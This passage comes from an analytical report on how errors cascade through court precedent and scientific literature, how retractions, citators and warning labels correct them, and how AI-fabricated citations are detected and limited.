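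*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the theory, describes both good and bad outcomes of imitation. Learning from others can combine information efficiently, but it can also lead people to inaccurate decisions or stop further learning.

### Models of precedent

Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, applied similar reasoning to appeals courts, which may learn from each other's decisions without having to follow them. In their model, each court has private information about how the supreme court would interpret the law and sees how other appeals courts have ruled in similar cases. As rulings accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information. Daughety and Reinganum cite a real example in which six appeals courts found a basic provision of a federal law constitutional before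 the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down.

Agreement among six courts is much stronger evidence if they judged independently than if they followed each other. If each court is right 70% of the time and judges independently, a unanimous group of six will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the courts follow each other as in the cascade above, a unanimous group will be wrong about 25% of the time. The example doesn't prove that the six courts followed each other, though, because they could all have independently misjudged what the Supreme Court would do.

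Daughety and Reinganum also explain why a shared mistake might last. Higher courts rarely review decisions on which lower courts agree, so they are least likely to review the errors that every lower court makes.

An older and more hopeful view compares precedent to a market. Prices combine information scattered among many buyers and sellers. Early scholars of law and economics thought that the rulings of many judges might similarly settle on efficient rules without anyone planning them, so that bad rules would gradually be replaced. Talley (1999), in *Precedential Cascades*, sets out this analogy and the objections to it. Judges are more insulated than firms from the consequences of bad decisions. They also see only the disputes that people choose to litigate, and this skewed sample may keep them from finding a good rule even if they try.

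*The Evolution of Precedent*, a working paper that models appeals judges, falls between the market view and the herding model. Its judges have personal biases and find it burdensome to change the law. Precedent reaches efficient rules only in very special circumstances, but under more plausible conditions it improves on average. This is somewhat reassuring about the law as a whole, but a particular mistake can still last for decades.

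Appeals give courts a check that the simple cascade model lacks. In *Careerist Judges*, a judge learns from other courts' rulings but also considers how her decision affects the chance of an appeal. The losing side may appeal if it expects to win. In the formula for *R*, an appeal increases *g* if the losing side notices the error.

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Scientists can run new experiments, which ought to protect them from cascades. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens when journals are more likely to publish positive results, which support a claim, than negative ones, and readers don't allow for this. Researchers test the claim repeatedly, and each published result raises or lowers other scientists' belief in it. Eventually the field either rejects the claim or accepts it as fact, which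 the paper calls canonization.

Suppose a claim is false, and each test has a 5% chance of supporting a false claim and a 40% chance of failing to support a true one. Of 100 tests, about 5 will be positive and 95 negative. Readers treat a positive result as strong evidence, because it is 12 times as likely if the claim is true (60% compared with 5%). A negative result is weaker evidence and cuts the odds that the claim is true by a little more than half (40% compared with 95%).

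If journals publish all 5 positive results and a tenth of the negative ones, the odds that readers give the false claim rise more than sixtyfold. If journals publish a fifth of the negative results instead, the odds fall to less than a fiftieth of their starting value. Nissen's team found that, with these error rates and a strict standard of proof, a field will probably accept a false claim unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published.

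Journals may not always meet that threshold. Nissen and colleagues cite a set of registered antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive studies appeared in print as positive. Only 3 of the 24 negative studies appeared as negative, and 5 others appeared as positive.

Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't necessarily reduce errors. If published results push belief in the wrong direction on average, more of them make the wrong conclusion more likely. In some versions of the model, stricter standards led the field to accept more false claims.

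The model's results also get worse when tests are less reliable than readers think. If false positives occur 25% of the time but readers assume 5%, a field can accept false claims even when journals publish everything. AI could conceivably cause such a gap if many research groups analyze their data with tools that make the same mistake, and readers treat the groups' findings as independent.

More reassuringly, true claims nearly always win acceptance in the model. Negative results may also become easier to publish once most people believe a claim, because they are then surprising. Far fewer false claims won acceptance when the model included this effect. Something similar seems to have happened with the theory that symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong support, but a growing share of later ones found none.

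But publishing contrary results helps only if researchers notice them, and they mostly overlooked the six experiments on muscle disease.

### Retractions in a network

LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2021), in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, modelled what happens after someone exposes an error. Each person in their network either has never heard a false claim, believes it, or knows it was retracted. At each step, two connected people meet. A believer passes the claim to anyone who hasn't heard it. Someone who knows about the retraction tells only believers, because the news means little to people who never heard the claim.

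The false claim therefore has a head start even when it and its retraction each begin with one person at the same moment. On average, 40% of people in a group of 10 believed the claim at its peak, compared with about 90% in a group of 1,000. If people never stop sharing what they know, the retraction eventually reaches every believer. If they share it for only a limited time, some believers may never hear the retraction and so keep their false belief permanently, even though nobody in the model is biased or stubborn.

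Delaying a retraction can sometimes make it more effective. If it is issued early, when few people believe the claim, those who know about the retraction seldom meet anyone who needs it, and they may stop sharing it before it gets far. If it is issued later, when most people believe the claim, it is relevant to almost everyone they meet.

Retractions also work better when they come from the original source, because they can follow the same paths as the claim. Correlated errors are harder to correct this way because they have no single source that could retract them.

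Memon, West and O'Connor (2026), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested the related prediction that retraction works better for well-known papers. They compared each of 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with unretracted papers from the same year, journal and field that had received the same number of citations. In the five years after retraction, papers that had been cited more beforehand lost more citations relative to their comparison papers.

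Well-known papers' larger loss of citations is partly inevitable, since a paper with few citations has few to lose. Among papers with at least one citation, well-known ones also tended to lose a larger percentage, but some of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Highly cited papers received more attention in the news and on social media around the time of retraction, but the length of the delay made no significant difference to that attention. The study therefore supports the prediction about well-known papers but doesn't show that delay itself helps. It also measured citations rather than beliefs, and researchers sometimes knowingly cite retracted work.

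Models like these can also be sensitive to their assumptions. Earlier models had suggested that research communities can benefit from having fewer connections. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) found that this result did not hold when the parameter values changed.

### The case for concern

The worry about shared AI errors comes down to an argument with five premises:

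1. AI models make mistakes.
2. Many of those mistakes are the same from one model or user to the next.
3. The mistakes get into documents that other people treat as authoritative.
4. Later authors seldom check what they reuse.
5. Reuse is faster than correction.

If all five premises are true, some shared mistakes of fact or law will probably become accepted authority. Each has some support but is open to a serious objection.

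Before AI had much influence, medical authors seriously misstated their sources in about 8% of quotations. A good model may do better, and if so, switching to AI should reduce errors if nothing else changes. But the number of affected documents also depends on how far each error spreads. Suppose AI halves the number of new errors but raises *R* from 0.7 to 0.9, because authors' tools share mistakes. Each error then ends up in an average of 10 documents instead of 3.3, so the total number of affected documents rises by half.

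People may also write more. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited fabricated works had published far fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, but had largely caught up by 2025. Their output relative to those peers roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN.

Whether institutions share mistakes in practice is less certain. Researchers have mostly tested models on identical questions, so errors at real institutions could be much less correlated. But if two institutions use the same model, wording their questions differently may not make their errors independent, especially when only a few wrong answers are plausible.

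Many errors also end up in documents that hardly anyone uses. Most of the known fabricated legal cases, for example, never got beyond a lawyer's filing. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that an invalid finding matters little if everyone ignores it, but does real damage when a field accepts it and builds on it.

This is a good reason not to judge the danger by the number of fabricated citations, but it doesn't show that influential documents are safe. Zhao's team found fabricated citations in journals of every rank. The rate was markedly higher in the least influential tenth of journals and markedly lower in the most influential tenth, with no consistent trend in between. A claim can also gain authority after publication, as the 80% recidivism figure did.

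Later authors might check more often if checking were easier. Software can already look up every reference in a paper, and Zhao and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that such tools could greatly reduce fabricated citations if publishers adopt them. They are more pessimistic about misrepresented sources and false statements in ordinary prose, where they think the gap between what models can produce and what checkers can detect is probably widening. That may be too pessimistic, since models that write better should also get better at comparing a claim with its source, although this comparison won't reveal errors in the source itself.

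Corrections sometimes stop an error from spreading. People have the strongest reasons to correct errors that do visible harm, cascades can collapse when new information arrives, and the retraction data suggest that corrections of well-known papers get more attention. But a correction can come too late. If two of the three later documents have used the claim by then, the correction reduces *k* only from 3 to 2, and *R* is still about 1.4. Someone also has to notice the error first, and Daughety and Reinganum's model suggests that this is least likely when everyone agrees.

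Even if all five premises are true, AI might leave institutions better off than they are today. Human authors check so little that, in the model, a tool that misses half of all errors reduces *R* from 2.1 to 1.3 if everyone uses it. AI could also help find old human mistakes. The misprint in *Roberge* survived for ninety years, but a tool that compared each quotation with the official text could have found it in minutes.

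The main danger is that people stop checking in other ways. If the tool always misses the same half of errors and nobody looks for them independently, *R* for those errors is 2.55. If one author in five still checks independently, with the same 90% success rate as before, *R* falls back to 2.1. The errors the tool misses would then spread no faster than they do now, and the other half would not spread at all.

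## How errors are corrected and why corrections fail to travel

An error can keep doing harm until people find it, mark the document that contains it, and flag the correction in later documents that relied on it. Courts and journals are uneven at the first two steps and hardly try to do the third. If a state's highest court overrules *Harlow v. Brent*, for example, the ten decisions that copied its three-year deadline stay unchanged in the databases.

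### What courts can do about a wrong decision

If the losing side appeals, an appeals court can reverse the decision, which changes the result, or vacate it, which cancels it and often sends the case back for another hearing, as happened with Nimat Shahid's divorce. Judges can also withdraw their own opinions, as Neals did. A court with enough authority can overrule a decision years later while deciding a different case, though the original litigants generally keep their result.

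Each of these steps produces a new document and leaves the old one unchanged, so a lawyer reading the old decision depends on a citator to learn what happened next. CEB's *Citator Definitions* (2019) lists the treatments that one California service marks as negative, including reversal, vacatur, overruling and replacement by a new statute. The service gives a milder warning for decisions that later courts criticized or limited.

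Even the strongest mark means only that the case is wrong on at least one point. A long opinion may settle several questions, and a later court may have rejected only one of them. Vanderbilt University Library therefore tells researchers to read the later cases carefully instead of relying on the mark.

Citators extend some corrections to later documents that rely on the error. Since 2018, Westlaw has put an orange warning on certain cases that rely on an overruled decision, even when no court has criticized those cases directly. But the warning appears only after a court has overruled the earlier decision.

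### How reliable the flags are

In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, compared three citators: Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), he took 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, issued in January 1984, and collected 357 later citations of them that at least one citator had labeled negative. He then read the later opinions to judge the labels himself.

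All three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 cases (15%), and they gave the same type of negative treatment in 40 (11%). According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), Hellyer found that Shepard's missed or mislabeled 33% of negative treatments, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%. He concluded that a lawyer's results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using".

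The worst errors involved four cases in Hellyer's data that the Supreme Court had overruled. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reports that each citator mislabeled at least one of them and one mislabeled three. Hellyer also found that one wrong label could lead to more wrong labels on related cases.

Hellyer's figures cover only citations that at least one citator had already called negative, where disagreement is most likely, so they don't show that a third of all citator labels are wrong. Many of the negative treatments were also mild. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused 239 of his examples, and in 156 of these the later court had merely distinguished, limited or declined to follow the earlier case. Only 30 involved a decision that a court had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated. On the other hand, Hellyer's sample could not include any negative treatment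 that all three citators had missed. It also came from one month at one court, and the companies have had eight years to improve.

The disagreement partly helps, because citators that make different mistakes can catch each other's. Susan Nevelow Mart, a former director of the University of Colorado's law library, found in 2013 that the relevant results from Westlaw and Lexis overlapped by only about a third. She recommended using several sources, but a firm that pays for only one service doesn't get this protection.

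A small 2026 test suggests that the gap remains. John Rizner, a product manager at the legal software company Filevine, looked up one mortgage case on both services. Westlaw listed 28 published decisions that had treated it negatively and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41%. That implies 12 decisions were on both lists, so Lexis lacked 16 that Westlaw had, while Westlaw lacked only one that Lexis had. But the test covered a single case, Filevine sells a competing citator, and the two services may differ on what counts as negative.

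AI could make citators cheaper, though the published tests are not very encouraging. Demir and Canbaz gave language models the paragraphs in which a court discussed an earlier case and asked how the court had treated it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable label from five broad categories 79.1% of the time. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. The model identified 21 of the 30 invalidated decisions. With more detailed labels, the best score was 67.7%.

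The nonprofit Free Law Project tested models on an easier task, spotting when one Supreme Court opinion overruled another (Gao, 2025, *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90% of the overrulings, but at least a fifth of those it reported were false. Current models are much stronger than those in either test and would probably do better. The organization planned to launch a free citator in 2026 (Free Law Project, 2025, *Our 2025 Director's Letter*). That would help the many people who represent themselves and can't pay for Westlaw or Lexis.

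A conventional citator follows citations, so it would miss a contradiction between a 1985 decision and a 2005 decision if the later one didn't cite the earlier. Filevine's new citator also searches for passages with similar reasoning and uses a language model to check whether they conflict. This could expose mistakes that entered several decisions separately, provided that some court got the point right. But the database does not yet include statutes, so the citator would not reveal that the legislature had shortened the deadline in *Harlow*. Its accuracy is also unknown, because the evaluation that Filevine showed to Legal Tech Monitor covered only a separate tool for checking briefs.

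### What happened to *Varghese*

When Judge Castel fined Mata's lawyers on June 22, 2023, he attached to his opinion the text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the case ChatGPT had invented. The attached copy had a watermark with an instruction not to cite it. Until then, the fake opinion had existed only in one lawsuit's court file. Westlaw and Lexis, the two services American lawyers use to check whether cases are real, still loaded the full text into their databases, with live links on the citations inside it.

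A law librarian who had been waiting for the opinion to appear noticed this and wrote to contacts at the companies the next morning. Within a few days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both companies had replaced the text of *Varghese* with a disclaimer and a picture of the fake opinion. Readers could still examine the opinion but could no longer click on its citations.

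Westlaw and Lexis now place a notice above any decision that discusses invented citations. Westlaw's notice says that the citations probably came from AI tools that a party or lawyer used, and that they "are not attributable to the Court". In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark, and it planned to explain what was wrong with each suspect citation. Both companies try not to link these citations, but they have occasionally linked one to a real case with the same volume and page number.

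By June 5, 2026, Lexis had marked 889 decisions with its notice, and Westlaw had marked 797 with its own. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases at the start of June. Some decisions have probably gone unmarked, though the lists use different criteria and may not cover the same courts.

By then, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Shepard's, or 265 times according to KeyCite. The Fifth Circuit was the only other court that had cited *Varghese*. It did so while disciplining a lawyer, as an example of the danger of invented cases.

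The warnings may have helped, but *Varghese* was also easier to correct than most errors. A judge had publicly declared it fake before any court relied on it, so there were no later decisions to fix. Most lawyers would have found it through one of two companies, which could change their copies almost at once. The case also became famous. The misprint in *Roberge*, by contrast, was still on Westlaw more than ninety years after the Supreme Court quietly fixed it.

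It is also unclear how many courts would have cited *Varghese* if the publishers had left the text and links alone. Later courts did not come to rely on the other fabricated cases described in earlier sections either. The count covers only court decisions that name the case, so it would miss any brief that cited it.

This treatment would not work for an error of substance. Publishers could replace *Varghese* with a picture because nobody needs to search or cite it. *Harlow* is a real decision that may be right about everything except the deadline, so people may still need to search and cite it.

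### Citing papers after their retraction

A journal that learns of a mistake can publish a correction, which leaves the paper standing, or retract the paper. A retracted paper usually stays online with a label and a link to a notice. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, collects these notices in a database. Crossref, the nonprofit that registers permanent identifiers for most scholarly articles, bought the database in 2023 and made it free to use. Some reference managers, such as Zotero, use it to warn researchers who have saved a retracted paper.

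Retracted papers aren't always labeled as retracted. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) cites a check of 150 retracted papers, which found that publishers had labeled 88% of the PDFs and that about 74% of the papers had links to their retraction notices. PubMed labeled all of the papers, while the version of the nursing database CINAHL that was checked labeled none. A researcher who downloaded a PDF before the retraction would still have an unlabeled copy.

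Hsiao and Schneider studied whether authors who cite retracted papers tell their readers about the retraction. They started with 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed and used software to find sentences citing them in about two million open-access articles. To allow for the time between writing and publication, they counted only articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, and found 13,252 such sentences. The software then looked for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" nearby, or a citation of the retraction notice, and the researchers checked the matches by hand.

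Only 722 of the sentences (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. They came from 430 of the 9,122 citing papers, or 4.7%. The true share may be a little higher, since an author could call a paper "discredited" without using any of the words the software looked for. Some medical journals take more than a year to publish, so a few authors may have submitted their manuscripts before the retraction. But these problems probably don't explain most of the other 95%. Authors also tended to cite retracted papers in the same parts of their articles as they did before the retraction, which suggests they were using the papers for the same purposes.

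Famous retractions are an exception. Hsiao and Schneider collected results from earlier studies, including these:

| Retracted work | Later citations checked | Share acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| One falsified trial of omega-3 fats | 112 | 4.5% |
| Two papers on Covid-19 | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, after its full retraction | 502 | 71.7% |

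More than a quarter of citations to Wakefield's paper did not mention its retraction, even though the paper is one of the most notorious in modern medicine. Authors who cite an obscure paper are much less likely to have heard about its retraction from the news or a colleague.

Even when citing authors don't acknowledge a retraction, it could still help if fewer authors cited the paper. Citations usually fall after a retraction, but they also fall as papers age. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes an attempt to separate the two effects. Four researchers had reported 172 clinical trial papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi to the journals in 2019, and they tracked how often others cited these papers. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, put an expression of concern or another notice on 79, and left 70 without a notice.

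Citations of the papers with and without notices followed nearly the same path, peaking 45 to 65 months after publication and then declining. The notices appeared about five years after publication on average, so many arrived just as citations were due to fall anyway. The four researchers think the result applies more widely, because the papers appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the study of citing sentences, is less convinced, because all the papers had the same author. In addition, only 23 of the papers were retracted. The much larger comparison by Memon and colleagues suggests that retractions do reduce citations, at least for well-known papers.

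Counting citations also misses authors who pick up the claim second-hand. The journal *Chest* retracted the omega-3 trial in 2008. The trial had reported that the fats reduced inflammation in people with a chronic lung disease, but one of its authors had falsified the data. The case study of this trial looked at 35 later papers that described its methods or results without mentioning the retraction, and then at 161 papers that cited those 35. Hsiao and Schneider report that 23 of the 161 relied on information from the trial without citing it directly. Most of the 23 took it from a single review article. Software that checks bibliographies for retracted papers would not flag any of them.

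Readers of that review seldom get a warning. Of the 722 sentences that acknowledged a retraction, 24 were warnings that an earlier review, guideline or other paper had included retracted work. Another 35 gave the authors' reasons for leaving a retracted paper out of their own analysis.

### Papers with fabricated references

Journals have barely begun to correct papers that cite works that don't exist. Topaz said that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still uncorrected, according to ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026). That means publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 Peer-Reviewed Medical Papers Have Fake Citations* dates the figure to the time of the audit, which ended in February 2026. The team based it partly on the Retraction Watch database.

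The figure suggests that publishers were finding very few fake references in published papers without outside help. It doesn't show that they refused to correct the other papers, since they may not have known about the errors. The team did not publish its results until May, and some of the papers were only weeks old when it checked them. Some of the flagged citations may also be genuine. Topaz's team has asked publishers to screen the papers they have already published. It also wants databases of unreliable papers to add a category for fake references, so that researchers can track the corrections.

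Even after outsiders find an error, marking it can take months. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its editors about academic freedom. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Two scholars said they had not written the articles the editorial attributed to them. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, was still investigating when the story appeared.

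Removing the fake references from that editorial would not be enough to correct it. One passage paraphrases a real article by Melanie Baak and her colleagues but credits the idea to one of the nonexistent papers. If the publisher only deleted the false reference, Baak's team would still get no credit and readers could not find the source from the editorial. Someone has to work out where each statement came from, which takes far longer than searching for a title.

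### Replacing a document quietly

Journals normally add a notice explaining what they changed and why, as Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* points out, but sometimes a publisher changes the online version without telling readers. René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud university medical center in the Netherlands, was reading about brain hemorrhages in animals when he saw identical images labeled as different groups. He reported the problem and later began to study these unannounced changes, which he calls stealth corrections. Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles* reports that he and his colleagues found 131 cases at several publishers. They gathered examples wherever they could, so the number doesn't show how common the practice is.

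Publishers disagree about which changes need a notice. In Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024), the publisher MDPI argued that it could remove articles from a special issue's web page without a notice because this did not affect the scientific record. Elsevier said it never corrects articles without a formal notice.

A silent fix helps new readers of a document but not people who have already relied on it, because they have no reason to look again. It can also make someone who quoted the old version correctly seem to have misquoted it. And if the old version disappears, nobody can work out how the mistake arose or which later documents inherited it. Mississippi's lawyers asked Wingate to put his original order back on the record, since they might have needed it for an appeal.

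The argument for removing false text is that people and software will keep finding it if it stays up. Two legal databases loaded the text of *Varghese* and added links despite the watermark over it. A chatbot could also rely on a false reference that a page still displays beside a small correction notice, just as ChatGPT relied on a page that cited Williamson's phantom article. Some false text, such as a wrong drug dose, is also dangerous to leave up. Elsevier's policy is to leave published articles unaltered as far as possible, but the company accepts that some need to be "corrected, retracted or even removed".

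Publishers can largely satisfy both sides by keeping a dated copy of the original, explaining what was wrong with it, and making the false text hard to search or link to. Westlaw and Lexis did roughly this with *Varghese*. However, this can make copied text harder to trace. A lawyer who searches for the case name will find Castel's opinion, because his discussion of the case is still text. But if she searches for a sentence that someone copied from the fake opinion into a brief, the picture of the fake opinion may not appear in her results, and she could miss the one document she could have used to trace the sentence.

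## Designs that limit the spread of errors

Because corrections reach few of the documents that need them, it makes sense to stop errors earlier, or at least slow them down. Fabricated citations are the easiest errors to stop, and the best place to stop them is in the software that writes the reference.

### Citing by identifier

A chatbot fabricates a citation by composing it from likely fragments. Tay describes a design in which the model never composes a citation at all:

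1. A database gives every passage a unique identifier. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves relevant passages along with their identifiers.
2. The model writes an answer from those passages and marks each claim with an identifier alone, such as R1. It doesn't write an author, title or year.
3. Ordinary software checks that every identifier in the answer belongs to a passage the system retrieved. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.
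4. The software replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

A model told to cite only real papers may still invent some, but step 3 just compares two lists, so an invented identifier can't get through.

In June 2026 Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that appear to work in a similar way. A verification service matched 93 to real works with high confidence, though 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. Tay looked up the other seven by hand and found they were real too. A sample of 100 can't rule out a fabrication rate of up to about 3%, which is higher than Zhao and colleagues' estimates for published papers. Even 3% would be far lower than the rate for the models without search in Naser's test.

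Web search alone doesn't prevent citation errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models web search and asked them for complete references to 931 papers, supplying each paper's title and authors. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail, and accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones, so the models were evidently still relying on memory. When a separate program fetched the official record and the model revised its reference to match, 78.3% were fully correct. Letting the model use the program while it was still searching helped less and introduced new errors more often (4.8% compared with 0.8%). The researchers built much of their answer key with the same program, although they cross-checked it against other databases, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

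Tay's design needs a closed collection of documents, so it doesn't work for the open web. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a weaker safeguard for web pages, a program that lets a model check whether its links work. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it. About a tenth of those were probably broken too, which would put the true figures nearer 1–3%. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed it.

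None of this prevents a tool from misrepresenting its sources. It can cite a real case by identifier and still misstate what the court decided, and the model can attach R1 to a claim it took from R2. Software that compares each claim with the cited passage catches some of these mistakes, but Tay warns that no method is foolproof. The design also depends on the index, because if a fake paper gets in, the software will produce a correctly formatted reference to it.

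### Checking references on arrival

Many authors will keep using tools without this safeguard, so journals also need to check submissions. Topaz and colleagues want journals to run automated checks before peer review, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Some journals already use software, but Tay notes that it typically checks a reference's format and whether its DOI, a permanent identifier that most articles have, leads anywhere. A nonexistent paper listed without a DOI would pass.

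Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five more-thorough checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from nonexistent works to real works cited with the wrong authors.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
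| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker, the best checker, missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. Such false alarms matter more in ordinary use, where fabricated citations are rare. If 27 of 10,000 references were fabricated, which is Zhao's estimated rate for PubMed Central, an editor using RefChecker would catch about 26 of them at those error rates. The editor would also have to look up about 5,000 real references, or about 190 for each fabricated one caught. The test covered only three documents, too few to establish a false alarm rate, and the rate may be much lower for typical papers. But even at 5%, the editor would look up about 19 real references for each fabricated one caught.

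An editor could run several checkers and look only at references that all of them flag. This would work well if the checkers made different mistakes, but four of the five search the same three databases (Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex), so all four would probably flag a real book missing from those databases. Authors who cite old, local or print-only works would then repeatedly have to prove that their sources exist.

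### Making authors answer for their references

Courts have mostly made the person who files a document responsible for checking it. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) justified its order on AI by saying that judges should not have to work out whether the cases in a filing exist. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced such local orders with a single statewide rule. Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After a hearing, a judge may punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

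Florida's rule doesn't mention AI, and the court barred local judges from requiring people to disclose that they used it. New York's new rule, by contrast, is addressed to people who plan to use AI, according to Black (2026), *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*. Florida's approach seems better for limiting errors, because a fabricated citation does the same harm whether a person or an AI produced it. It also avoids arguments over whether a lawyer who used an ordinary search engine has used AI.

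The new sentence about authorities is strict, at least on paper. Signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their knowledge, but this sentence has no such qualification. Read literally, it covers an honest mistake like the nonexistent Wisconsin case that a lawyer's side got from Bloomberg Law. It also covers people without lawyers, who are least able to pay for a legal database. "Accurately cited" might mean that the volume and page are right, or that the case supports the claim. Under either reading, a brief complies if it correctly reports *Harlow*'s outdated three-year deadline.

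Signing doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the citations. Judges could already fine lawyers for fabricated citations, as Judge Castel did in 2023, so the rule may mainly make the duty to check hard to overlook. It is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

arXiv relies on a harsher penalty. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to nonexistent papers, now risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports. Software helps find suspect papers, and readers can report others. After the year is over, arXiv may accept only work that has passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

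A severe penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", which protects innocent authors but lets doubtful cases go. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that suspect papers already strain the staff and volunteer moderators, and that detection tools soon go out of date as AI changes and authors adapt. The peer review requirement may add little protection, since most of the fabricated citations that Zhao's team followed from preprints into journals survived peer review.

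### Whether automatic checks make people careless

A common objection to automated checks is that people will trust a green tick and stop reading the source. That could outweigh the check's benefit, because reading a source can reveal misrepresentation as well as fabrication.

Suppose that 1,000 draft references include 3 that are fabricated and 80 that misrepresent a real source, roughly the proportions in medical papers. If authors open one source in five and notice every problem in those, they will catch about 17 of the 83 errors. If software also catches every fabricated reference and authors read as much as before, the total rises to 19. But if authors open only half as many sources, it falls to 11. In this example, if authors cut their reading by more than about 15%, they and the software together will catch fewer errors than authors caught without it.

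The real effect could be much smaller. Most reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey already didn't check references thoroughly, so they have little checking to give up. Software also saves time that a careful author could spend reading. Its designers can reduce the risk by showing the relevant passage next to the claim, and by reporting that a source exists but nobody has checked what it says. A journal could measure the effect by having someone read a random sample of cited sources before and after it introduces a checker.

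### Keeping checks independent

Checking a document for errors of substance requires evidence from outside it, and it helps if the checker hasn't seen other people's answers. In 2002, the economist Daniel Sgroi analyzed one way to arrange this. A planner makes some people, whom Sgroi called guinea pigs, decide early, before they can see what others chose.

In the earlier example of judges who each read a statute correctly 70% of the time, an ordinary cascade settles on the right answer about 75% of the time. If the first 11 judges instead rule without seeing each other's decisions, their majority will be right about 92% of the time, and later judges can follow it.

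The guinea pigs can't learn from anyone, so each is right 70% of the time, when some of them could have reached 75% by following others. Among 100 judges, keeping the first 11 independent adds at most about 0.6 wrong rulings on average to their cases, but it prevents about 15 in the other 89. The legal system benefits overall, though the people whose cases come first are worse off.

Guinea pigs help much less if they share mistakes. Suppose that on a fraction *r* of questions all 11 judges rely on the same AI model, which is also right 70% of the time, and that they judge independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then *r*, and the majority is right with probability

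0.92(1 − *r*) + 0.70*r*

This comes to 87% when *r* is 0.25, 81% when it is 0.5 and 76% when it is 0.75. Hossain's team measured a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models on a different task. At that level the figure is about 80%, so more than half of the gain over a single judge is lost.

Adding more judges or models can't fully make up for the errors they share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculated the effect of having an unlimited number of AI agents vote, using correlations measured between openly available models from different families. If each agent is right 80% of the time, the majority would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as one agent alone. The range is wide because the correlation varies so much from one pair of models to another.

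Some dependence between voters' errors can make a majority more accurate. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarizes Ladha's 1992 finding that this can happen when groups of voters tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. Opposing lawyers may err in opposite directions to some extent, since each has a reason to make different mistakes from the other.

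Using a second AI model is a weaker safeguard than giving the checker different evidence. A less capable model that reads the current statute could easily be a better check than a stronger one that answers from memory. The wording of the question also matters, because a checker asked "Is it three years?" may simply agree, while one asked "What deadline does the statute set?" has to find the answer.

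Some people may risk relying on their own evidence so that others can learn from their choices. *Altruistic Observational Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2016) reports two experiments comparing people whose choices later participants could see with people whose choices nobody saw. Those whose choices were visible went against their own evidence significantly less often, but only when following the crowd offered a fairly small financial advantage. Busy judges with hundreds of cases have a much stronger reason to follow earlier decisions, so the effect may not extend to them.

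### Limiting the authority of a document

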